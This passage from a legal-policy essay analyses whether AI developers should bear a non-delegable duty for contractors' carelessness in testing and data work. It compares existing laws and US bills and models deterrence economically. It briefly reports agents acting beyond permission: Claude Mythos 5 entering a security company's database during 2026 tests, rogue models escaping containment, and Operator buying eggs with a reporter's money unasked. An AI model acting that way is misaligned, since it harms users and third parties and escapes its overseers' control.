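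The objection is stronger for data work. Thousands of people may have rated a model's answers, and no developer could call them all as witnesses or prove that each was careful. If courts demanded that, developers would be strictly liable for any failure that nobody could trace. Courts could instead accept evidence about the process, such as the raters' instructions, the error rate in random samples and what the developer did when it found mistakes. A statute should say that such evidence can be enough, since the shipping cases mostly concern a few identifiable workers.

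## How much of this do existing laws and current bills already require?

The wholesaler whose agent deleted its customer database could sue even without a fitness duty. It probably has a contract with the developer, it can claim in negligence, and in some places it might also try product liability. A fitness duty would be useful only where those claims fail.

How much a law already requires depends mostly on four features: whether the developer is liable for a contractor's negligence, whether anyone must have been at fault, which losses and victims the law covers, and whether a contract can exclude liability. The Hague Rules settle all four for carriers. The table compares the main existing laws with three American proposals. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. In October 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability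 Act, and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act. Congress has enacted none of them. Few courts have applied any of these rules to an AI agent, so several entries in the table are inferences.

| Law or proposal | Does the developer answer for a contractor's negligence? | Must anyone be at fault? | Which losses and victims? | Can a contract exclude liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
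| Negligence, US and England | Not usually | Yes, the developer | Injury and property damage; purely financial loss only in limited cases | Often against business customers, never against strangers |
| US product liability | Yes in effect, if the agent is a product and the work made it defective | No, though the test for bad design resembles negligence | Injury and damage to other property | Not for injury |
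| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes in effect, if the work made the agent defective | No | Individuals' injuries, private property and private data | No |
| EU AI Act | The developer must comply, whoever does the work | Yes, before the Commission can fine a model's developer | None, because fines do not go to victims | No |
| California's AB 316 | No change to the ordinary rule | Depends on the claim | Depends on the claim | No change to the ordinary rule |
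| UK automated vehicle Acts | An insurer pays first, whoever was careless | Not for the insurer's payment | Injury and most property damage in road accidents | Only in narrow cases |
| AI LEAD Act | Unclear in negligence; irrelevant under strict liability | Depends on the claim | Includes financial and reputational harm, but companies may be unable to sue | Not unreasonably |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Unclear | Yes | Harm from hacking | Rarely relevant, since most victims have no contract |
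| CLAIM Act draft | Probably irrelevant | No | People harmed by AI agents | Rarely relevant to third parties |
| Fitness duty | Yes | Yes, someone who prepared the agent | For the legislature to decide | Yes, unless the statute forbids it |

### Negligence and the terms of service

A victim who sues in negligence has to show that the developer itself was careless. *MacPherson v Buick* (New York, 1916) shows when a company can be liable in negligence for a defect in a supplier's part. A wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed on a new car, and the owner was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but the court held that buying from a reputable supplier did not excuse Buick from inspecting it, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. If no reasonable inspection could have found it, that reasoning would not have made Buick liable,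 however careless the wheel's maker had been. Similarly, an AI developer would have to check a contractor's work but would not be liable for mistakes that proper checks could not reveal.

Customers may have a stronger claim in contract. Under English law, a business that supplies a service implicitly promises to use reasonable care and skill, and it may be liable if a subcontractor performs the service badly. In *Wong Mee Wan v Kwan Kin Travel Services* (1995), a customer of a Hong Kong tour company died on a lake in China because a subcontractor's employee drove a speedboat carelessly. The Privy Council held the company liable because it had promised to provide the tour, not just to arrange for others to provide it. A developer would be in a similar position if it promised a carefully prepared agent, but not if it promised only access to a model in whatever condition.

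Developers have written their terms with this in mind. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American users offered its services "as is" and capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a wholesaler that pays $200 a month and loses $500,000 could recover at most $2,400.

English law restricts contract terms that exclude or cap liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only where the exclusion is reasonable. Consumers have similar protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. American courts more readily enforce a cap between businesses, although many refuse to do so for gross negligence or deliberate harm. In both countries, a cap does not bind people who never agreed to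 it.

Both countries also restrict claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property that can be damaged, so it is unclear whether the restriction covers a deleted database. If data does not count, the wholesaler's negligence claim could fail even if the developer's own engineers had been careless. A non-delegable duty would not change that, since it affects only whose carelessness the developer is liable for.

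### Is an agent a product?

American product liability law largely avoids the question of contractors, because courts look at the condition of the product when the manufacturer sold it, not at who made it defective. In *Vandermark v Ford* (1964), the brakes of a new car failed, and Ford argued that its dealer might have caused the defect during final preparation. The Supreme Court of California held that Ford could not delegate its duty to deliver cars free of dangerous defects. Ford was liable whichever part of the work it had left to others, even if no one had been negligent. This rule is stricter than the one in *The Muncaster Castle*, which still lets a carrier escape liability by proving that everyone took care.

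The difference is smaller for design defects. Many states require a claimant to show that the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, which is close to showing that it should have done so. Most faults in an agent would probably count as design defects, since every copy of a model has the same parameters. A claimant might call some of them manufacturing defects, for instance if a contractor had labelled data contrary to the developer's instructions, so that the finished model differed from the one the developer had designed. Such a defect would affect every copy of the model, whereas a manufacturing defect in a car usually affects one vehicle or one batch, and the traditional categories do not clearly provide for that.

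Product liability law helps a victim only if the agent counts as a product. Traditionally a product was a physical object, and courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to services or ideas. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) summarises the facts of the leading AI case, *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, took his own life in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case.

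According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge accepted that the chatbot app could be a product because the claims concerned defects in its design rather than what it expressed. That distinction should help people harmed by agents. Deleting a database or sending a payment is an action, so the developer can less easily argue that the claim is about words. Bad advice is harder to classify. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), by the business law professor Deven Desai, mentions a suit that parents brought against OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, which led to her death. OpenAI could argue that such a claim depends on what ChatGPT expressed.

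*Garcia* is also weak authority because it is an early ruling by a trial judge, and no appeal court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Even if other judges follow it, product liability will not cover most business losses. In a 1986 case about failed turbines on oil tankers, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer owes a commercial buyer no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging only itself. The buyer has to rely on its contract, so the cap on liability is still a problem.

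Desai also discusses strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, a rule that goes back to an 1868 English decision about people who keep something likely to do harm if it escapes. Desai thinks lawyers could use the rule when a company loses control of software meant to stay in an isolated environment. It would suit the 2026 testing incidents better than product liability, because the developers were testing the models, not selling them to the victims. But the rule does not apply to activities in common use, and a billion people now use AI. Desai answers that a rogue model unavailable to most people is not in common use. No court is known to have accepted that argument.

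### The European directive

The EU has settled most of the dispute over whether software is a product. Under its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and a company that develops an AI system is that system's manufacturer. The directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Free and open-source software is exempt from the new directive unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

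The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, the victim can claim against the manufacturer, and usually against the component's maker as well. A developer could therefore be liable for a defect in a base model even if it had inspected the model carefully, whereas the shipping cases would probably excuse it.

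The directive also covers defects that arise after release. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the product remained within its control and the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates. For an agent that runs on the developer's own computers, this comes close to the continuing duty in the Rotterdam Rules.

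The rules also make it easier for victims to prove their claims. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, or if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

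A manufacturer has one defence that resembles the exception for latent defects. It is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may withdraw this defence for some products. Even a careful company is liable if that knowledge made the defect discoverable. A developer could not use the defence if its contractor missed a known kind of fault, or if it had never heard of the relevant research.

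The directive is strict, but it covers a narrow range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they did not use exclusively for work, and the destruction of data they do not use professionally. The wholesaler therefore has no claim, although a person whose agent deletes the family photographs does. Where the directive applies, no contract can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

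Britain has kept the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive. It is doubtful whether software that does not come inside a physical product counts as a product under that Act. An English victim of a cloud-based agent may therefore have to prove negligence where a French victim would not.

### Laws that do not compensate victims directly

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce EU-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and intrusion. A developer can hire outside firms for this work but remains responsible to the regulator for compliance. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

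The AI Act does not give victims a claim for damages. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier. A breach of the Act might still help a claimant, because under the new Product Liability Directive a court must presume a defect when a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered. It is uncertain whether those requirements include the duties on model developers, most of which concern systemic risks rather than accidents to individual users.

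Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If an agent deletes a database after an outside tester carelessly approved the agent for use, the developer cannot blame the agent's autonomy. But the developer can still argue that it chose a competent tester, supervised the work properly and was not negligent itself. AB 316 therefore leaves open the excuse at issue in *The Muncaster Castle*, that the defendant had delegated the work to a competent contractor.

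The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to a fitness duty. Before the government authorises a self-driving vehicle, it must designate a company, usually the maker or the software developer, to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company must show that it is of good repute and has enough money to meet its obligations. A person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while it is driving itself. The government has planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

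Under an earlier Act, from 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without proof of fault and can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim. The victim gets money quickly, but the question of whether a developer is liable for its contractors' carelessness can still arise when the insurer tries to recover. The insurer may have to prove that a software developer was negligent, and the developer may reply that the careless party was a testing firm. The 2024 Act does not expressly make the developer liable in damages for that firm.

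### Lawsuits as the White House's policy

American victims depend especially on these general rules because the federal government has preferred lawsuits to regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

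Several lawyers doubt that existing laws adequately cover harm caused by AI agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". At a Senate hearing on 30 September, however, another law professor, Paul Ohm, said that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Ohm still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

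If lawsuits are to replace regulation, it matters more that developers can't defeat them by blaming a contractor. Bessent's statement, taken literally, would make creators liable for everything they build, which is more than either negligence law or a fitness duty requires. But it is a policy statement and creates no rights for victims.

### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would let claimants sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning users, or for a system that did not meet an express promise. They could also sue by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use. The developer would then be strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", so a contractor's role would not matter.

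The negligence route is less clear. Under the bill, "design" includes choosing the training data and training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning the system. Developers often give this work to outside firms. But the claimant would have to show that "the developer failed to exercise reasonable care", and the bill does not mention contractors. That leaves the ambiguity that divided the English courts over the Hague Rules. A judge might find that a developer took reasonable care by hiring a good testing firm, or that the testing itself had to be careful. One more sentence in the bill would settle whether a developer is responsible for its contractors' carelessness.

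A contractor might count as a developer, since the term covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" the system. Victims could then sue it too, but only if they could find out which contractor made the mistake.

The provisions on loss contain a similar gap. Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", and the section on developers' liability has "harm to business or consumer" in its title. But only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals can sue. The bill defines "person" to include companies but doesn't define "individual", which American courts usually take to mean a human being. The wholesaler might therefore suffer a loss that the bill covers but have no right to sue for it, unless it is one person's business rather than a company.

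The bill would also bar enforcement of any term that waives a claimant's rights or "unreasonably limits liability". Courts would have to decide whether a cap of twelve months' fees is unreasonable. Carriers have a clearer rule, since the Hague Rules set a minimum liability cap per package and void any lower one. Under the bill, a claimant could recover from the deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and the deployer could then seek repayment from the developer. States could keep their own stronger protections.

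The Hawley–Murphy bill is narrower. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes it as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Roll Call's earlier account of Hawley's plans referred to "reckless design", which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions. The bill could make a developer liable for its own poor containment of a test. It is much less likely to make the developer liable for a testing firm's mistake, because the same wording would also define a crime, and courts are reluctant to convict one company for another's carelessness unless a statute clearly requires it.

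Trahan's draft is probably the strictest of the three. A press release distributed by Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. If it became law in that form, victims would have little use for a separate fitness duty.

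Other drafts would create a general duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a March draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to include a duty of care for AI companies in a draft that would also override state AI laws. If a new federal duty covered only the developer's own conduct and displaced stricter state rules, some victims could be worse off. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

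The RISE Act of 2025, according to the text on congress.wiki, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its system's errors when a professional uses the system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish and maintain documents about the system's limitations, and it would lose the immunity if it had been reckless. A client harmed by a law firm's agent could therefore have no claim against the developer even if the developer's staff had been careless.

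The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that deals more directly with contracts. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model, unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void any contract between businesses that moved a frontier developer's liability onto others. That would stop a developer from passing the cost of claims on to its customers, but it would not by itself make the developer answer for its contractors.

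None of the bills seems close to becoming law. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and no later vote on it is known. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as introduced, although the senators' press release only announced it. Trahan's bill is still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Desai notes that several candidates who won in the November elections want to regulate AI.

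### Where a fitness duty would change the result

A non-delegable duty would probably add little where strict product liability already applies. If an agent corrupts a French hospital's allergy records and a patient is injured, the patient will be able to claim under the new directive without proving that anyone was careless. A fitness duty would give the patient a weaker claim, because the developer could defeat it by proving that everyone had been diligent. One might expect the duty to add most where strict product liability does not apply, as with services, purely financial losses and contracts that disclaim liability.

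The second half also holds for services. Suppose the same accident happens in an American state whose courts decide that a cloud-based agent is a service. Suppose also that the developer chose and supervised an outside testing firm well, but the firm carelessly missed the fault. The patient would probably lose an ordinary negligence claim against the developer but would win under a fitness duty. This advantage will shrink if more judges follow *Garcia*, and it would largely disappear for injuries if Congress adopted strict liability.

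Making a duty non-delegable does not change the rules on financial loss or disclaimers. Even if the wholesaler proved that a contractor's negligence was attributable to the developer, it could still lose because its loss was purely financial, or win and recover only $2,400. Cargo owners do better because their contract makes the carrier liable for the loss of the goods, and the Hague Rules stop the carrier from contracting out of that liability. A fitness duty for AI would need both kinds of provision to help the wholesaler.

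A legislature might hesitate to go that far, because one faulty update could interrupt thousands of businesses on the same day and cause losses greater than the value of any single ship's cargo. Shipping law dealt with large losses by limiting what the carrier pays for each package. A statute could similarly set a fixed minimum liability that contracts could raise but not lower.

The largest gap may be for companies that have never dealt with the developer. During one of the 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's database. A company in that position cannot use the EU directive, which protects only individuals, and it would struggle to use American product liability law if nobody had sold the model. It also has no contract that would limit or support its claim. To hold the developer liable when only the firm that ran the test was careless, the company would need a non-delegable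 duty that began before release, or a court willing to treat such testing as abnormally dangerous.

A statute that created the duty would also have to preserve existing strict liability claims. Cargo owners gave up the absolute promise of seaworthiness in return for a duty that carriers could not exclude. People injured by a defective agent have no reason to make a similar exchange where product law already gives them strict liability claims that the developer cannot exclude by contract.

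## Would the duty make developers invest more in safety?

A fitness duty would compensate some victims who now have no claim. Its supporters would also want it to prevent harm by giving developers a financial reason to care how well outside firms do their work. Whether it would prevent harm depends mainly on how much each company has to lose and whether the developer can tell good work from bad.

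### When it matters who is liable

Suppose the law makes only the contractor liable for its mistakes, and the contractor can pay for any harm they cause. The contractor will take every precaution that costs less than the claims it prevents, and will include the expense in its price. If the law makes the developer liable instead, the developer can have the contractor promise to reimburse it, and each company bears the same costs as before. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) showed that a hirer and a contractor can reach the same financial arrangement under either rule whenever the contractor can pay every judgment in full. If bargaining also costs little, the choice of rule should make little difference to safety.

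The choice matters more when the contractor is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000.

Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. But a company that is liable for every accident, is neutral about risk and has assets *y* smaller than *L* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The lower its assets, the less care it takes, and if its assets are low enough, it takes none.

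### A check that only a rich company would buy

Suppose an outside firm could check an agent before release for $3 million, cutting the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall by $7.5 million, from $10 million to $2.5 million, so the check would be well worth its price.

If only the testing firm is liable and it has $10 million in assets, the check reduces its expected losses by 1.5% of $10 million, or $150,000, so it will not spend $3 million on the check. The developer could pay extra for the check, but if it is not liable, it has little financial reason to.

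Making the developer liable solves the problem if the developer can pay in full, because the developer then saves the whole $7.5 million by running the check. A developer that can pay only $150 million would save just $2.25 million, so it skips the check, as the testing firm did. Running the check saves a developer money overall only if it has more than $200 million in assets.

That point does not depend on the size of the loss. If the agent could cause $50 billion of harm, the same check would be worth $750 million to society, but a developer with $150 million would still skip it.

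The largest developers could pay for a $500 million loss. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims. For harms of about this size, a fitness duty would move liability from contractors with few assets to developers that could pay. The duty would have much less effect when the developer is small or the harm is enormous.

The present rule also rewards a developer for choosing a contractor with few assets. Without the check, victims lose $10 million on average and can recover only $0.2 million from the testing firm. The developer and the testing firm avoid the other $9.8 million and can share the benefit through a lower price. Sykes describes an oil company, Cities Service, that leased a petrol station for almost nothing to an operator with few assets. A victim of the operator's carelessness could not claim the station, because Cities Service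 owned it. The operator could go bankrupt and find another job, and the company could find another operator.

Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, identify a second bad incentive. A company may avoid supervising a contractor closely because a court might then treat the contractor as an employee and hold the company liable for the contractor's wrongs. A fitness duty would remove both incentives for the work it covered.

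Some evidence suggests that companies do arrange their business this way. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared more and less hazardous American industries and estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

A legislature could deal with this problem more narrowly by making the developer liable only when its contractor cannot pay. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), predicting that New Jersey would let a victim recover from a company that had hired a contractor with less insurance than was usual in the trade. Sykes finds this approach promising but objects to using trade practice as the standard, because a whole trade might use contractors that cannot pay.

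Liability also gives developers little reason to prevent very small losses unless many victims can sue together. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Few people would sue over that sum, whoever the law made liable.

### What the developer can see

A developer liable for a contractor's work still has to get the contractor to do it well. Sykes thinks this is easy when the hirer can check the precautions with little effort. A highway authority, for example, can see whether a contractor has put up barriers around roadworks, and can refuse to pay if they are missing. Making the authority liable should therefore improve safety.

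The effect of such a duty is harder to predict for car brake repairs, because it depends on facts that are difficult to establish. Some American courts hold car owners liable when a mechanic repairs the brakes badly, but most owners cannot judge the work. If victims sue the owner, and the owner finds it too expensive to recover the money from the mechanic, the mechanic may have less reason to be careful than if the owner were not liable. Sykes thinks this might not matter if the mechanic's mistakes come from lapses of attention, which money does little to prevent, or if bad repairs drive away enough customers.

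Some of the safety work that AI developers buy is easier to check than the rest. A developer can readily confirm that a test environment has no internet connection. Judging whether a red team searched imaginatively for dangerous behaviour is harder, because a report of no faults may mean that the agent is safe or that the team was unskilled.

Skill is a particular problem because a contract cannot easily require exactly the right amount of learning. *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, Arlen and MacLeod's study of American health insurers, distinguishes the care a doctor takes with a patient from the effort the doctor has already put into learning. They cite research finding that between 20% and 50% of primary care doctors did not know of, or did not use, new evidence on the best treatments. In their model, if damages equal the patient's loss, making the insurer liable instead of the doctor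 is strictly better when doctors cannot pay the damages and makes no difference when they can.

That result concerns insurers that review doctors' decisions and can refuse to pay for a treatment. A developer similarly influences the tests it commissions by setting the budget, the deadline and the testers' access. If it demands results in 48 hours, it limits how carefully the testers can work.

A fitness duty might add little incentive to make the easiest checks of a contractor's work, because ordinary negligence law already requires them. The duty would matter most for precautions that might save the developer more than they cost but that a court would not expect of a reasonable supervisor. For example, a developer could plant known faults in a model to see whether its testers find them, or pay a second firm to repeat a sample of the tests. A fitness duty gives the developer reason to find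 out how effectively supervision reduces mistakes, while under ordinary negligence it has to ask only how much supervision a court would expect.

### How taking care can end liability

The figures for the $3 million check are based on strict liability, under which a company that bought the check would still be liable for the remaining 0.5% risk. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care is not liable. If it was careful in every other way, buying the check would therefore save it the full 2% of its assets that it would otherwise expect to lose.

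| Company | Saving if it remains liable after the check | Saving if due care ends its liability |
|---|---|---|
| Testing firm with $10 million | $0.15 million | $0.2 million |
| Developer with $150 million | $2.25 million | $3 million |
| Developer able to pay $500 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |

For the developer with $150 million, the check now saves as much as it costs, and a slightly richer developer would buy it. Shavell proves more generally that strict liability makes a company gradually more careful as its assets rise. Under a negligence rule, the company's care also rises gradually at first, but then jumps to the right level while its assets are still smaller than the harm it could cause.

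This result depends partly on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, companies that cannot pay in full take more care under strict liability. One reason is that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so it does not bear their full cost. In the example, this lowers the break-even point under strict liability only from $200 million to about $199 million, because bankruptcy is so unlikely after the check.

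A fitness duty would fall between the table's two columns, because the developer would have to prove that everyone it used had taken care. Suppose a developer that bought the check and was otherwise careful still failed to prove this half the time. The check would then save it 1.75% of its assets instead of 2%, and the break-even point would rise from $150 million to about $171 million. If proof were impossible, the duty would have the same effect as strict liability.

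Even a well-run project may include a careless worker. Arlen and MacLeod make a similar point about medicine, where doctors who have studied hard still make negligent mistakes. A developer that relies on thousands of people cannot be sure of avoiding liability, however much it spends on safety. This weakens its incentive to spend, but also gives it a reason to have one team catch another's mistakes before they cause harm.

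Under ordinary negligence, the developer only has to choose and supervise the testing firm reasonably well, so better testing may save the developer itself almost nothing.

Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity from a lawsuit can deter companies more than the money they lose. A ruling that a contractor had been careless would probably embarrass a developer less than evidence that its own managers had ignored a danger. The fitness duty might therefore affect a developer's reputation less than its expected damages.

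### Harm too large to pay for

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for catastrophic harm. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. A company's lawyers can make that argument to its managers before the release, and they could still do so under a fitness duty.

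Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how limited this advantage is. In it, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose between three safety programmes. The first costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%, the second costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and the third costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the second or third.

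The numbers support that only for the second. Under strict liability, the developer's total expected costs, including its own share of the damage, would be $60 million with the first programme, $75 million with the second and $205 million with the third, so it would choose the first. If the second programme were enough to satisfy a court, the developer would no longer expect to pay damages after adopting it. The second programme would then cost the developer $50 million, making it the cheapest choice.

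But the third programme is by far the best for society, because it brings the combined cost of precautions and expected damage down to $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the second and just over $2 billion for the first. Damages alone could not make the developer buy it, because a developer that did nothing would expect to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, which is half the programme's price. If a court insisted on the third programme, the developer would do best to ignore the court and return to the first.

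A fitness duty has the same limit, because it can make the developer pay for a contractor's mistakes but cannot make the developer lose more than it owns. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* similarly argues that executives tend to put extreme risks aside instead of paying to reduce them. For harm on this scale, a legislature would need other tools, such as direct safety regulation, which Shavell recommends considering when injurers lack assets.

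### How much developers would release

Strict liability affects whether a company releases an agent, as well as how carefully the company prepares it. After the $3 million check, the agent in the first example would still cause $2.5 million of expected harm. If the developer expected to earn only $1 million from the agent after paying for the check, strict liability would make the release unprofitable. Under a fitness duty, the developer could release the agent and keep the $1 million, because the remaining harm would not be due to anyone's negligence.

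Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks negligence has a serious weakness. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that because courts in negligence cases ask which precaution the developer should have taken, they do not address dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A prudent developer would likewise withhold an agent whose remaining dangers were too great. But this reply is strongest in extreme cases. Courts would probably not call a developer careless for the release that earns $1 million and causes $2.5 million of expected harm, especially if customers also benefited.

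Strict liability can also prevent releases that would do more good than harm, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that early use of an AI system can help developers improve it for people who have not yet bought it. The developer cannot charge those people for the benefit. So neither rule produces the right number of releases in every case, and the better rule depends on whether the harm or the benefit to outsiders is larger.

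### Looking for unknown dangers

Claimants can use a developer's own findings about dangers against it, so the developer may prefer not to look for them. Ramakrishnan warns that such findings can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to punish serious misconduct. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation not to investigate.

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm from dangers it didn't know about, so it would benefit from discovering those it could fix. But evidence that its model can cause harm would also be more damaging, since the claimant would not also have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks the second effect could make matters worse.

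Under a fitness duty, a developer would have less to gain from ignorance, because it would have to prove it had looked for the dangers a careful developer would look for. But it would gain little protection from research that went further. A developer that spent $20 million researching a new kind of danger might find nothing, or might find a problem that its rivals could legally ignore until it told them. Governments may have to require or pay for some of this research. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability is not enough, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate their models properly.

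### Changes in who does the testing

Some developers would respond to a fitness duty by doing more work themselves. The duty would not itself favour employees, but a developer can usually watch its own staff more closely than contractors. Doing more work in-house could be an improvement if the developer had been using contractors only to avoid liability. It could also mean losing specialists who know more than the developer's staff or notice things the staff have stopped seeing.

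Developers that kept using contractors might prefer large, well-insured firms so that they could recover the cost of a claim. Small firms could lose business even if they were the best at finding faults.

More worryingly, developers might commission fewer outside evaluations. A developer could not escape liability by omitting an essential test, but it might skip an optional one for fear of being liable if the evaluator did it badly. A statute could reduce this fear by excluding liability for carelessly performed optional tests, provided they neither made the agent more dangerous nor replaced the developer's own work.

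The duty could also produce a lot of defensive paperwork. Developers would keep records to prove their diligence, and some of those records would be more useful for persuading a judge than for improving safety. A developer might also delay a release to repeat tests unnecessarily, or keep a useful agent for internal use instead of releasing it. A delay is worthwhile if it gives testers time to find a serious fault, so we could not tell whether the duty had worked from the number of delayed releases alone.

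### Evidence from ships and hospitals

No known study has measured whether liability for seaworthiness made ships safer. The effect would be difficult to measure because some form of the duty has existed for centuries, during which ship design, safety rules and navigation have all changed.

Oil spills provide only weak evidence that liability makes companies invest more in safety. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 greatly increased shipowners' potential liability for spills, and tankers spilled much less oil in American waters over the following decade. But the Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, so it is unclear how much liability contributed to the fall.

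The evidence is better in medicine, where American states have changed their liability rules at different times. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, compared rates of preventable harm in hospitals in five states that limited damages for pain and suffering in the early 2000s with rates in other states. Patient safety gradually declined in the five states. Even kinds of harm that rarely lead to lawsuits became more common, which suggests that hospitals had become less careful in general.

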